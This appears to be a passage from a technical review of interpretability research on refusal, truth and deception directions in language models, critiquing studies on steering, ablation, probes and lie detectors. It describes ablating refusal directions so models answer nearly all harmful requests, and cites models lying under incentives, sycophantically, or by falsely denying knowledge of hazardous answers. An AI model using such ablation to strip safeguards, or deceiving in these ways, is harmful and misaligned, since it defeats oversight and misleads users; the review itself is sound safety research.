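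The study counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This crude method works reasonably well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human judgement on replies to XSTest, where refusals are fairly hard to recognise. Phrase matching gave the same result as the human annotators on 90% of the replies on which they agreed with each other, and a classifier called WildGuard did so on 96%.

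The result doesn't seem to depend on one style of safety training. The developers of Llama and Gemma used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, while the developers of Qwen and Yi fine-tuned on example answers. However, Arditi and colleagues call their study an existence proof and say that the meaning of the directions remains unclear.

### Harmfulness or refusal?

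The models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference in means could reflect how harmful the request is, whether the model is about to refuse, or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They also cite Zou and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, who had earlier used similar pairs of prompts to find what they took to be a representation of harmfulness, distinct from refusal.

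Steering and ablation can't establish that a difference-in-means vector represents refusal. Suppose a model's activations had two numbers, one for the harmfulness of the request and one for refusal, and the model refused whenever the second number was high. Harmless requests that it answers average (0, 0), and harmful ones that it refuses average (2, 1). The difference in means is then (2, 1), which is mostly harmfulness and has a cosine of only 0.45 with the refusal axis. The vector still passes both causal tests, because adding it to a harmless request gives (2, 1), so the model refuses, and ablating it from a harmful request gives (0, 0), so the model answers.

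Several later studies separate detecting harm from refusing. Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, as evidence that models may already encode information about harm in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's message. The recipe for finding the refusal direction uses activations from the template markers after that token. Joad and colleagues also cite Zhang and Sun, who in 2026 split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal.

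Joad and colleagues sorted prompts for Gemma 2 9B into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it, and computed differences between the groups. The table compares these differences with the usual refusal direction, which they computed from a large pool of harmful prompts that the model refused and benign prompts that it answered.

| Difference between group averages | What varies | Cosine with the usual direction |
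|---|---|---|
| Harmful and refused − benign and answered (small samples) | harmfulness and refusal | 0.92 |
| Harmful and refused − harmful and answered | refusal | 0.47 |
| Benign and refused − benign and answered | refusal | 0.10 |

In the two-number model, both contrasts that vary only refusal would give (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the usual direction. In Gemma, the direction from harmful requests has a cosine close to that, but the direction from benign requests is nearly perpendicular to the usual one. The two refusal-only directions have a cosine of 0.28 with each other. Noise can't explain this low value, because directions from separate halves of the benign data have a cosine of 0.77.

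Gemma does not seem to add one fixed "refusal" vector to every request it refuses. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign requests. I would put slightly less weight on the exact numbers than on the pattern, since the groups can't be perfectly matched.

A model presumably answers the harmful requests that look least harmful, so the difference between refused and answered ones may still partly reflect harmfulness. The cosine between the usual direction and the benign-refusal direction also depends on the choice of prompts, rising to 0.39 when the usual direction came from XSTest.

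### Cones and categories

If harmful and benign refusals involve different directions, "the refusal direction" may be one of many. Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions can mediate refusal and that together they form a cone. A cone is the set of all vectors that one can make by adding up a few basic vectors with weights of zero or more:

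v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

The cone spanned by v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1) contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1). If every vector in the cone makes the model refuse, then v₁ and v₂ both cause refusal even though they are perpendicular. A difference in means would return one vector from the cone, and the choice of prompts would determine which.

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of request that a model should decline or can't fulfil, using 32 prompts from the category and 32 benign ones. Seven categories concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person. The paper labels one of the seven "over-refusal", but according to its appendix, the prompts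 in that category are the unsafe ones from XSTest.

According to the paper, the cosine between two categories' refusal directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6. In the published matrix, which covers only Gemma 2 9B, the cosine averages 0.71 between two safety categories, 0.64 between two non-safety categories, and 0.42 between a safety category and a non-safety one. Directions from separate samples of the same category have cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

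Much of the 0.5 cosine may come from the study's design rather than from partial agreement, because ten of the eleven categories took their benign prompts from the same pool. If three groups of prompts had nothing in common and their average activations were equally far apart, those averages would form an equilateral triangle. The arrows from the benign corner to the other two corners would be 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

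XSTest has its own benign prompts, while all the other categories share a pool. The XSTest direction has an average cosine of 0.12 with the four non-safety directions, compared with 0.47 for the other six safety directions. XSTest's benign prompts also imitate harmful ones, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that the matrix overstates how much safety refusals share with other refusals. XSTest's average cosine with the other safety directions is 0.55, which can't be due to shared benign prompts because XSTest doesn't use the pool.

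Adding the directions had a more uniform effect. Half of the 200 test prompts called for refusal, and the unmodified model refused half of each kind. At the strength reported in the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93% of the benign ones. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, except that the direction for incomplete requests raised Llama's refusal rates only to 65–70% and left Qwen's at about 50%.

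At a moderate strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38–40% of benign prompts, while the safety directions made it refuse 56–82%. As acknowledged in the paper's appendix, the two groups have "nearly the same effect" mainly at the highest strengths, because their effects can't differ much once a model refuses nearly everything.

The choice of direction also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing, and this effect differed between families. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, all its refusals cited its limitations as an AI. When they steered Llama and Qwen with directions derived in the same way from the same category of prompt, the most common reason was safety.

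Ablation separates the categories more clearly than steering does. Ablating a single category's direction removed 0–14% of refusals in Gemma, 14–39% in Llama, and 1–74% in Qwen. In another test, ablating one safety direction in Gemma left it refusing 0–15% of the requests in each safety category and 34–45% in each non-safety category. Gemma had refused all of these requests before, so the ablation also removed more than half of the non-safety refusals. Refusals for different reasons evidently overlap in Gemma but don't depend on a single direction.

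The paper's main evidence for a shared core is a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories. The plain mixture removed an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen, which makes the case for a shared core a good deal weaker than the paper's reported figures of 81%, 70% and 87% suggest. Those higher figures match the best of several versions in the appendix, and the version behind the Qwen figure used a single dataset.

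Joad and colleagues also looked for the core with a sparse autoencoder. For each category, they listed the 1,000 components that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones, and they report that nearly 900 appear on all eleven lists. That can't be right, because some pairs of lists in the paper's tables share fewer than 800 components. The smallest overlap between two lists, 731, is still large, although using the same benign prompts for every category will have contributed to it.

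### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, give every refused question its own control, which avoids the problem of a shared benign pool. They built 213 sets of four questions with similar topics and wording. One set includes a request for the phone number of a fictional character, which the model can't know, and a request for the number of a named neighbour, where answering would invade her privacy. The controls are requests for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

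The main study used the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a copy of each that the researchers had trained further on refusals due to ignorance and refusals for safety. They kept only the question sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. For each model and each kind of refusal, they computed the average shift in activations from control to refused question. At the layer where the two shifts were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. For two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

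There is some evidence that the part these shifts share concerns refusal. In the final layer of the further-trained Llama, this shared part favours words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". Adding either shift also made the further-trained models refuse more of the control questions, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma.

However, part of the common direction may be the difference between individuals and public institutions. In the phone-number example, both refused questions are about a named person, and both controls are about an institution. The instructions for writing the controls recommended public institutions for both kinds of question.

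Probes transferred better in one direction than the other, a difference that cosine similarity cannot capture because it is symmetric. Probes trained on the safety questions were 80–86% accurate on the ignorance questions, while probes trained on the ignorance questions were only 58–63% accurate on the safety questions, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, and that ignorance refusals have a larger component of their own.

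The same asymmetry could arise from the probes' thresholds. Suppose the controls average (0, 0), the safety refusals (1, 0) and the ignorance refusals (2, 2). The shifts from the controls to the two kinds of refusal have a cosine of 0.71. A probe trained on safety refusals classifies anything with a first number above 0.5 as a refusal, which includes the ignorance refusals. A probe trained on ignorance refusals requires the two numbers to total more than 2. The safety refusals total only 1, so this probe misses all of them and is 50% accurate.

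Yet that probe scores every safety refusal above every control, so its AUROC is 1. The study reports transfer as accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a missing signal from a badly placed threshold.

Son and colleagues also propose that a model first commits to refusing and only later determines the reason. Their evidence is that a component specific to ignorance stays near zero through most of the network and separates the two kinds of refusal in the last layers. But activations tend to grow with depth, and the measure doesn't correct for this. The asymmetry between the probes is also already present in early layers.

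### Refusal in other languages

Translating a prompt changes its wording but largely preserves its meaning, so it can show whether a refusal direction depends on wording. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) builds on a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who translated the English prompts from the original refusal study into 13 languages.

Ivanova reports that Wang and colleagues found roughly parallel refusal directions across languages. Ablating a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai prompts made refusal collapse in every language they tested. Models refuse harmful requests fairly reliably in those three languages. They often fail to refuse in Yoruba, and the direction derived from Yoruba prompts showed more limited transfer.

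Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Language of the request | Unmodified model | English direction ablated | Language's own direction ablated | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 100 | 100 | — |
| Belarusian | 25 | 100 | 96 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 98 | 72 | 41 |
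| Tajik | 92 | 99 | 92 | 43 |

The refusal direction found with Belarusian prompts works, and ablating it removed most refusals in English too. The directions found with Bashkir and Tajik prompts don't work even in their own languages. Ablating the Tajik direction had no effect on refusals of Tajik requests, and ablating the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir requests.

The model refuses so little in Bashkir and Tajik that ablation has little left to remove. Ivanova therefore divides each change by the largest change possible:

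(after − before) / (1 − before)

On this scale, the English direction scores 0.81 in Bashkir and 0.89 in Tajik, while the Bashkir direction scores −1.30 in Bashkir and the Tajik direction scores 0 in Tajik.

Ablating the Tajik direction raised the share of unrefused requests from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, which is 63% and 30% of the possible increase. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from languages with such weak safety behaviour fail to control refusal reliably in any language therefore seems too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction may well contain part of the refusal direction, though a comparison with random directions would show how much of the increase comes from general disruption.

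The directions are probably weak because the model hardly separates harmful from harmless requests in these languages. On a separation score that is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for distinct ones, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. The Bashkir direction was also more similar to the English one at later layers than at the layer where Ivanova computed it.

These results all come from one model and from machine translations checked by someone with knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. The percentages count every reply that isn't a refusal, including any too garbled to be useful.

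### What recurs?

Across five model families, a direction computed from a broad set of harmful requests has a large effect on refusals of harmful requests. This is narrower than the original result, because Gemma 2 9B does not have one vector responsible for all its refusals. The direction computed for that model depends on which refused prompts are used, and ablating it leaves some kinds of refusal in place.

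A more sceptical possibility is that the method itself produces the result. If a model can tell dangerous requests from everyday ones, its mean activations on the two will differ, whether or not it ever refuses. This could explain why the method finds a direction in every model, and why the same anchor texts scored so similarly on Kim and Han's directions for different families.

A vector can separate two sets of prompts without affecting refusal, so separation alone doesn't explain the causal results. This seems to have happened in Bashkir, where Ivanova applied the same method to translations of the same prompts and the resulting vector didn't work. But if Qwen barely understands Bashkir, it may not have recognised the harm in the prompts, so we can't tell from this case whether a working direction requires recognition of harm, a tendency to refuse, or both.

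A cone or subspace fits the evidence better than a single vector. It allows directions with low cosine similarity to have similar effects when added, and some refusals to survive when one direction is removed. It is also a weaker claim, because a subspace with enough dimensions could fit almost any result. Showing that a subspace recurs would require finding about the same number of dimensions in several families, with similar relations between the directions. The matrix of cosines between refusal categories exists for only one model.

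Model families most plausibly share a representation of harmful requests that refusal depends on. One could test this by computing the four-group contrasts in several families and transferring each direction from one family to another. If the direction for refusing benign requests transferred as well as the usual refusal direction, refusal itself would recur. If only the directions that include harmfulness transferred, the models would mainly share a way of recognising harm, and each might turn that recognition into a refusal differently.

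## Directions that separate true from false statements

A truth direction is harder to check than a refusal direction, which researchers can compare with whether the model refuses or answers. Whether a statement is true depends on the world, but a model's activations contain only what the model learned about the world in training. A direction that separates true statements from false ones may reflect that knowledge, but it may also reflect familiar wording or the instructions in the prompt. This matters for lie detection, because a detector should flag false statements that contradict what the model learned, but not those that repeat something it learned wrong.

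### Why a truth direction can fail on negated statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. It failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on statements containing the word "not". The classifier had apparently learned to detect something that accompanies truth in affirmative statements but not in negated ones.

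Marks and Tegmark studied this problem in Llama 2. They wrote sets of simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and made negated copies of some sets. A statement's truth may be correlated with other properties, such as the probability of its text. For the statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log probability assigned by Llama 2 70B is 0.85. For the negated statements it is −0.63, because the model assigns the highest probability to "France" among countries after "The city of Paris is not in".

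One way to test whether truth probes merely measure probability is to train other probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These other probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are not reliably the more probable ones, so the truth probes must detect something besides probability.

The causal evidence is less clear. The shift described earlier, along the difference in means from the city statements, moved Llama 2 13B's verdict on false statements 77% of the way toward "true". A shift along the difference in means from likely and unlikely text moved it 70%. Marks and Tegmark ran this test on statements about Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so it can't separate the two very well. When the shifts were reversed to move true statements toward "false", the truth direction had a clearly larger effect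 (90% against 54%).

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true among affirmative statements and from true to false among negated ones.

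Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). After we subtract μ, "Paris is in France" lies at (1, 2) and its negation at (−1, 2). The table adds a second pair of statements and shows how each statement scores along two directions.

| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Activation − μ | Dot product with t_G | Dot product with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
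| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | 1 | −3 |

Using only the two affirmative statements gives the difference (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which points along (1, 2). This direction ranks the affirmative statements correctly and the negated ones backwards. Using all four statements fixes this because the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the polarity-sensitive part cancels and the difference in means points along t_G.

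Adding "not" reverses both τ and p, so a statement and its negation have the same second number. In this example, the second number depends only on whether the sentence pairs Paris with the right country, not on whether it affirms or denies the pairing. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a feature like this, which they call "close association", could interfere with truth probes.

The ranking came out backwards because t_P is longer than t_G. In general, along the difference in means from affirmative statements, true negated statements outscore false ones by an amount proportional to

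‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

So the direction separates true from false negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, does not separate them if the lengths are equal, and separates them with the labels reversed if t_P is longer. The angle between t_G and t_P does not change this.

Bürger and colleagues tested their account on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, with statements on six topics. They estimated both directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, although the data used to estimate it contained neither.

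They found a similar pair of directions in the chat versions of Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 27B. They also found one in the base version of Llama 3 8B, so chat training can't be the only source of these directions. Marks and Tegmark's results all come from Llama 2.

This is recurrence in the weakest sense distinguished earlier, in which the same method works on each model when applied separately with the same statements. Bürger and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing activations in this subspace changes a model's answers. They claim only that the subspace has at least two dimensions, and they note that any others might differ between models.

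### How layer, task and prompt change the direction

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities are almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. Their AUROC on the negated versions is close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovers only in the middle layers.

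The lengths of the two directions explain this, since the variance each accounts for grows with its squared length. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues chose for Llama 3 8B, each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more. The formula above therefore predicts that the probe will first invert, then fall to chance, then work. The prediction is only approximate because Poulis and colleagues fitted their probes by logistic regression.

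Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the one that separated true from false negations of those statements. The two directions were perpendicular further on, and aligned in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a passing stage of the computation and not a universal property of truth directions. That seems right for the polarity-sensitive direction, but it doesn't count against the general direction, the one that remains after the transition. Anyone comparing two families therefore has to compare them at the same stage. If one model's layer came before the transition and the other's came after it, a probe for affirmative statements could seem to reverse its meaning between models that process negation in the same way.

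The task also matters. Poulis and colleagues used statements that require progressively more steps to check:

- For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", truth becomes readable in early to middle layers.
- For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", it becomes readable much later.
- For counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, a probe trained on the task itself reaches an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities gets only 0.57 on lists of five.

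Counting statements become harder to classify once they list three cities. With two, the model can check each city separately, as it would two facts joined by "and". A probe trained on one-operation sums scored 0.96 on simple facts at layer 25, even though the two kinds of text have little in common. But a probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums.

The failures on hard tasks may occur because the model represents the truth of complicated statements in some other way, or because it has not computed whether they are true. An 8-billion-parameter model that has to classify "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" as true or false without writing down any steps may well fail to compute the answer. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. The statements also get longer as they get harder.

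Finally, they compared bare statements with the same statements inside a prompt that first asks whether the statement is correct and ends with "Answer:". For simple facts, the two sets of activations gave nearly perpendicular truth directions. With the question but without the closing "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence also changed the direction, though less. So at least part of the effect comes from the cue to answer rather than the request to judge truth.

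The drop in performance on hard tasks appeared in all four models tested: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the Llama models, a prompt that asked for a judgement helped probes trained on arithmetic to work on simple facts, while in the Gemma models it mainly helped probes trained on counting.

### Truth, belief, intention and instruction

A probe that separates honest answers from lies could be tracking whether the statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether the model intends to deceive, or whether it was instructed to deceive. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's belief as what it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. Intending to deceive here means that misleading the reader serves a goal the model is pursuing. The table shows cases in which these four things do not coincide.

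| Case | True? | Believed? | Meant to mislead the reader? | Instruction to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a wrong date by mistake. | no | yes | no | no |
| A model playing an estate agent with a sales target denies a termite problem. | no | no | yes | no |
| A model gives the wrong capital in a story, as the user requested. | no | no | no | yes |
| A model that the user has told to play a dishonest person states a fact. | yes | yes | unclear | yes |

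Marks and Tegmark deliberately study only the first column. They exclude deception and compliance, such as when a user asks for an incorrect answer and gets one. But they chose statements whose truth or falsity the models had very likely learned, so the first two columns almost always agree in their data.

Bürger and colleagues tested their detector on role-play scenarios, including the one with the estate agent. They trained it only on simple true and false statements, and it sorted 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies by Llama 3 8B with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The training data contained no lies, so the detector can't have learned from it to recognise an instruction or a motive to lie. The model mostly lied when it had an incentive to, so the detector could in principle have responded to the incentive. But when a scenario contained an incentive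 to lie and the model replied honestly, the detector still classified the reply correctly 82% of the time. This check is weak because there were only six such replies.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied a case like the one in the last row of the table. They paired true and false statements with a prompt telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods in this setting, they counted the true statements as lies. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe that had learned only truth, with its sign reversed by the labels, would have scored close to 0, and one that had learned nothing about truth would have scored about 0.5. This probe probably learned a mixture of truth and something specific to the dishonest role.

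Probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than chance on the inverted lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe that tracked literal truth in every context would have scored close to 0, because the true statements here are labeled "lie". The instruction to be dishonest must therefore change the part of the activation that these probes measure.

The same probes also failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to a science question in order to agree with the user. They worked well on five kinds of ordinary truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Ying and colleagues reproduced their key findings in smaller Llama models and in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B.

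### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe trained on one kind of truth may miss a more general direction, so these failures don't show that a model has several unrelated representations of truth. When they trained a single probe on all their datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one dataset. They propose that models have truth directions ranging from general ones to ones that work for a single kind of truth.

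To find directions specific to one kind of truth, they first extracted several general directions and removed them from the activations. They then trained new probes on one kind of truth at a time. Each new probe was accurate on the kind it was trained on and close to chance on the others. Bürger and colleagues had similarly found that, after they removed both of their directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but not about other topics.

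Ying and colleagues also found directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. After they removed information about one kind of truth from the activations, probes for the other kinds were still perfectly accurate on their own data, but some no longer transferred to certain other kinds. Different kinds of truth seem to have overlapping sets of directions.

A direction that works on every dataset, including the inverted one, can't be a direction for literal truth, because it has to score true statements higher in ordinary text and false ones higher in the inverted set. This is the negation problem again, with "pretend to be dishonest" in place of "not". A component that changes sign with the context, like t_P, solves it, but t_G alone would fail. The general direction may therefore track something closer to whether a statement is honest by the standard of the conversation.

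The general direction also did poorly in a steering test. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1 8B along various directions and measured the ratio of its preference for correct answers to its preference for incorrect ones on factual questions. The specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average (0.05 in log terms), and the general one lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in log terms). Neither effect is large. The general direction may have done worse because it mixes in sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions.

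The study also offers a better measure of similarity between two probes. For probe directions w_A and w_B, it is

(w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It is therefore not very mysterious that it predicts transfer, because a probe that scores texts almost exactly as the test set's own probe does will also classify them about as well.

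Still, the result confirms that ordinary cosine similarity can understate how much two directions agree. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied vary appreciably in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Cosine similarity may therefore also understate the agreement between the nearly perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found for different prompts. But some of Poulis and colleagues' probes also lost accuracy when applied to the other prompt, so the measure doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

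### Lie detectors in more than one family

The probes described so far were each used only in the model they were trained on. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) transfers a deception probe between Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. Like Kim and Han, Nyoma trains a classifier on anchor coordinates in one model and applies it in another. The anchors are 48 neutral prompts. The honest examples are answers to short questions about 24 facts, and the lies are answers to the same questions in a fiction game where the model has to answer falsely.

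The classifier had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.98 for every ordered pair of models, with a mean of 0.933. A test with shuffled labels showed that such scores were very unlikely to arise by chance. But the test can't show which property of the lies the classifier detects. Every lie in these data is false, contradicts the model's knowledge, was produced on instruction, and comes with a different, longer prompt.

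Nyoma addressed the difference in prompts in two ways. One was to collect more lies in a bluffing game, where the model chose a falsehood and had to make the user believe it. The mean AUROC was still 0.821 when both the game and the model differed between training and testing, so the classifier probably doesn't just recognise the wording of the fiction game. However, both games tell the model to say something false, so the classifier may be detecting the instruction to deceive.

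The other control padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the lie prompts. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked honest answers above lies almost every time. Nyoma found that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler and considers that result unresolved.

The padding control also adds filler only to the honest prompts, so it removes the difference in length between the classes but introduces a new one. This weakness affects the successful pair too. A fiction game of the same length in which the character answers correctly would be a better comparison. The transferred probe is promising evidence about two small models from different developers, but it doesn't yet show that they share a representation of deception.

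Steering experiments on Qwen2.5 1.5B gave no evidence that the deception direction causes lying. Adding the direction to honest answers produced no coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts.

Al Zami and colleagues addressed the problem of wording by finding lies and honest answers that consist of exactly the same sentence. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. A detector that appears to find these lies may therefore just recognise the phrase "I do not know".

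One study tested two kinds of direction and rebuilt both in each model. The first, a persona direction, is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. At the middle layer, an extended version of this direction transferred across kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single dataset in three of the four models, but it failed in Qwen. The study then restricted the dataset of hazardous questions to replies with the same wording and compared the scores of three persona directions with those of 1,000 random directions. The persona directions stayed within the random range in Llama and Qwen and reached its edge in Gemma, while one of them exceeded it in Mistral. Much of what the persona directions detect on this dataset is evidently phrasing.

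The second kind was a knowledge direction. Al Zami and colleagues used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question they inserted the same two scripted denials of knowledge, which were false for the first group and true for the second despite the identical wording. The resulting direction separated real lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth.

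This is a much more careful test of belief than the others, but it can't rule out every alternative explanation. The two groups of questions differ in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. A second set of more closely matched questions reduced this to 86%, and the direction built from it passed all the tests the researchers had fixed in advance. None of their detectors is yet accurate enough to rely on. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six they evaluated caught at least half of the lies in any model.

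### Truth-related heads within a lineage

Other evidence concerns which attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer, carry information about truth. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave a model some context, a question, and either a truthful or a hallucinated answer, and trained a separate probe on the output of every head. A head's "Truth Score" is the accuracy of its probe. The score measures how well the probe detects whether an answer is faithful to the supplied text or image, not whether a statement is true on its own.

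The researchers compared the scores of Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, with those of two LLaVA models, which other developers made by training Vicuna to take images as input. They made the same comparison for Qwen2.5 7B and two of its multimodal descendants. Within a lineage, the scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 on a single dataset. Between Vicuna and its descendants, the correlations were still about 0.51 to 0.64 when the datasets differed. Between Vicuna and Mistral 7B, they were only 0.04 to 0.08.

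Attention heads keep their roles within a lineage because fine-tuning barely changes their weights. Choi and colleagues found that the average distance between head weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. When the researchers amplified a descendant's high-scoring heads, using the parent's scores worked about as well as using scores measured in the descendant.

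The low correlation between families is harder to interpret. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, so head 5 in one model has no particular relation to head 5 in another. Two families could have equally good truth-related heads in different positions and still show almost no correlation. As with the raw cosines between refusal vectors, the result shows that a vendor can't reuse a list of heads in an unrelated model, but unrelated models may still share a way of representing truth.

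### Which of the four recurs?

The best-supported case is a direction for the truth of simple statements. The method has worked in several generations of Llama, in Mistral and in two generations of Gemma, and Ying and colleagues extended parts of the result to Qwen2.5. The causal evidence covers fewer models. Marks and Tegmark intervened only on Llama 2, although Sadeghi and Becker's steering experiments, described earlier, included truthfulness in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their study also used a linear map to transfer truth probes between families, as discussed in a later section.

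This evidence fits either a truth direction or a belief direction, because the models have learned the correct answer for almost all the statements. Belief is the more plausible reading. A model that has learned a false "fact" has no other source for the truth, so its activations should mark the false statement as true. Researchers could test this with statements that a model consistently gets wrong. If the general truth direction followed the model's answers on those statements, it would be a belief direction, and they could then check whether the same holds in each family.

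There is less evidence for a direction that represents belief alone. The knowledge direction clearly separated identically worded replies in only two of four models. It also concerns whether a model knows an answer, which is related to but different from whether it believes a particular statement.

A probe can detect traces of an instruction to deceive, and many models probably share these traces because the instruction appears in the prompt. Nyoma's transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 is consistent with a shared direction for this instruction. But the prompts in that experiment also differ in other ways, and the result for Phi-3 shows how much those differences can matter.

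None of these experiments isolates an intention to deceive. In most of them, the deceptive reply is also false and contradicts information encoded in the model, so a belief direction would be enough to detect it. Isolating intention would require comparing honest replies with misleading replies that use the same words and contain only true sentences. An example of such a misleading reply is an estate agent's accurate but carefully selected list of recent repairs.

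## Sentiment directions

Sentiment, the positive or negative attitude a text expresses, is a useful comparison for refusal and truth because it is an ordinary concept that appears throughout reviews, fiction and everyday conversation. Tracking it should help a model predict text, with or without safety training. If sentiment directions recur across models as readily as refusal directions do, the recurrence of refusal directions may not need an explanation specific to safety.

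### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model that predated transformers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of a sentiment direction in transformers. It used base models from two families, OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia, with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Base models have had no safety training, so safety training can't explain the findings.

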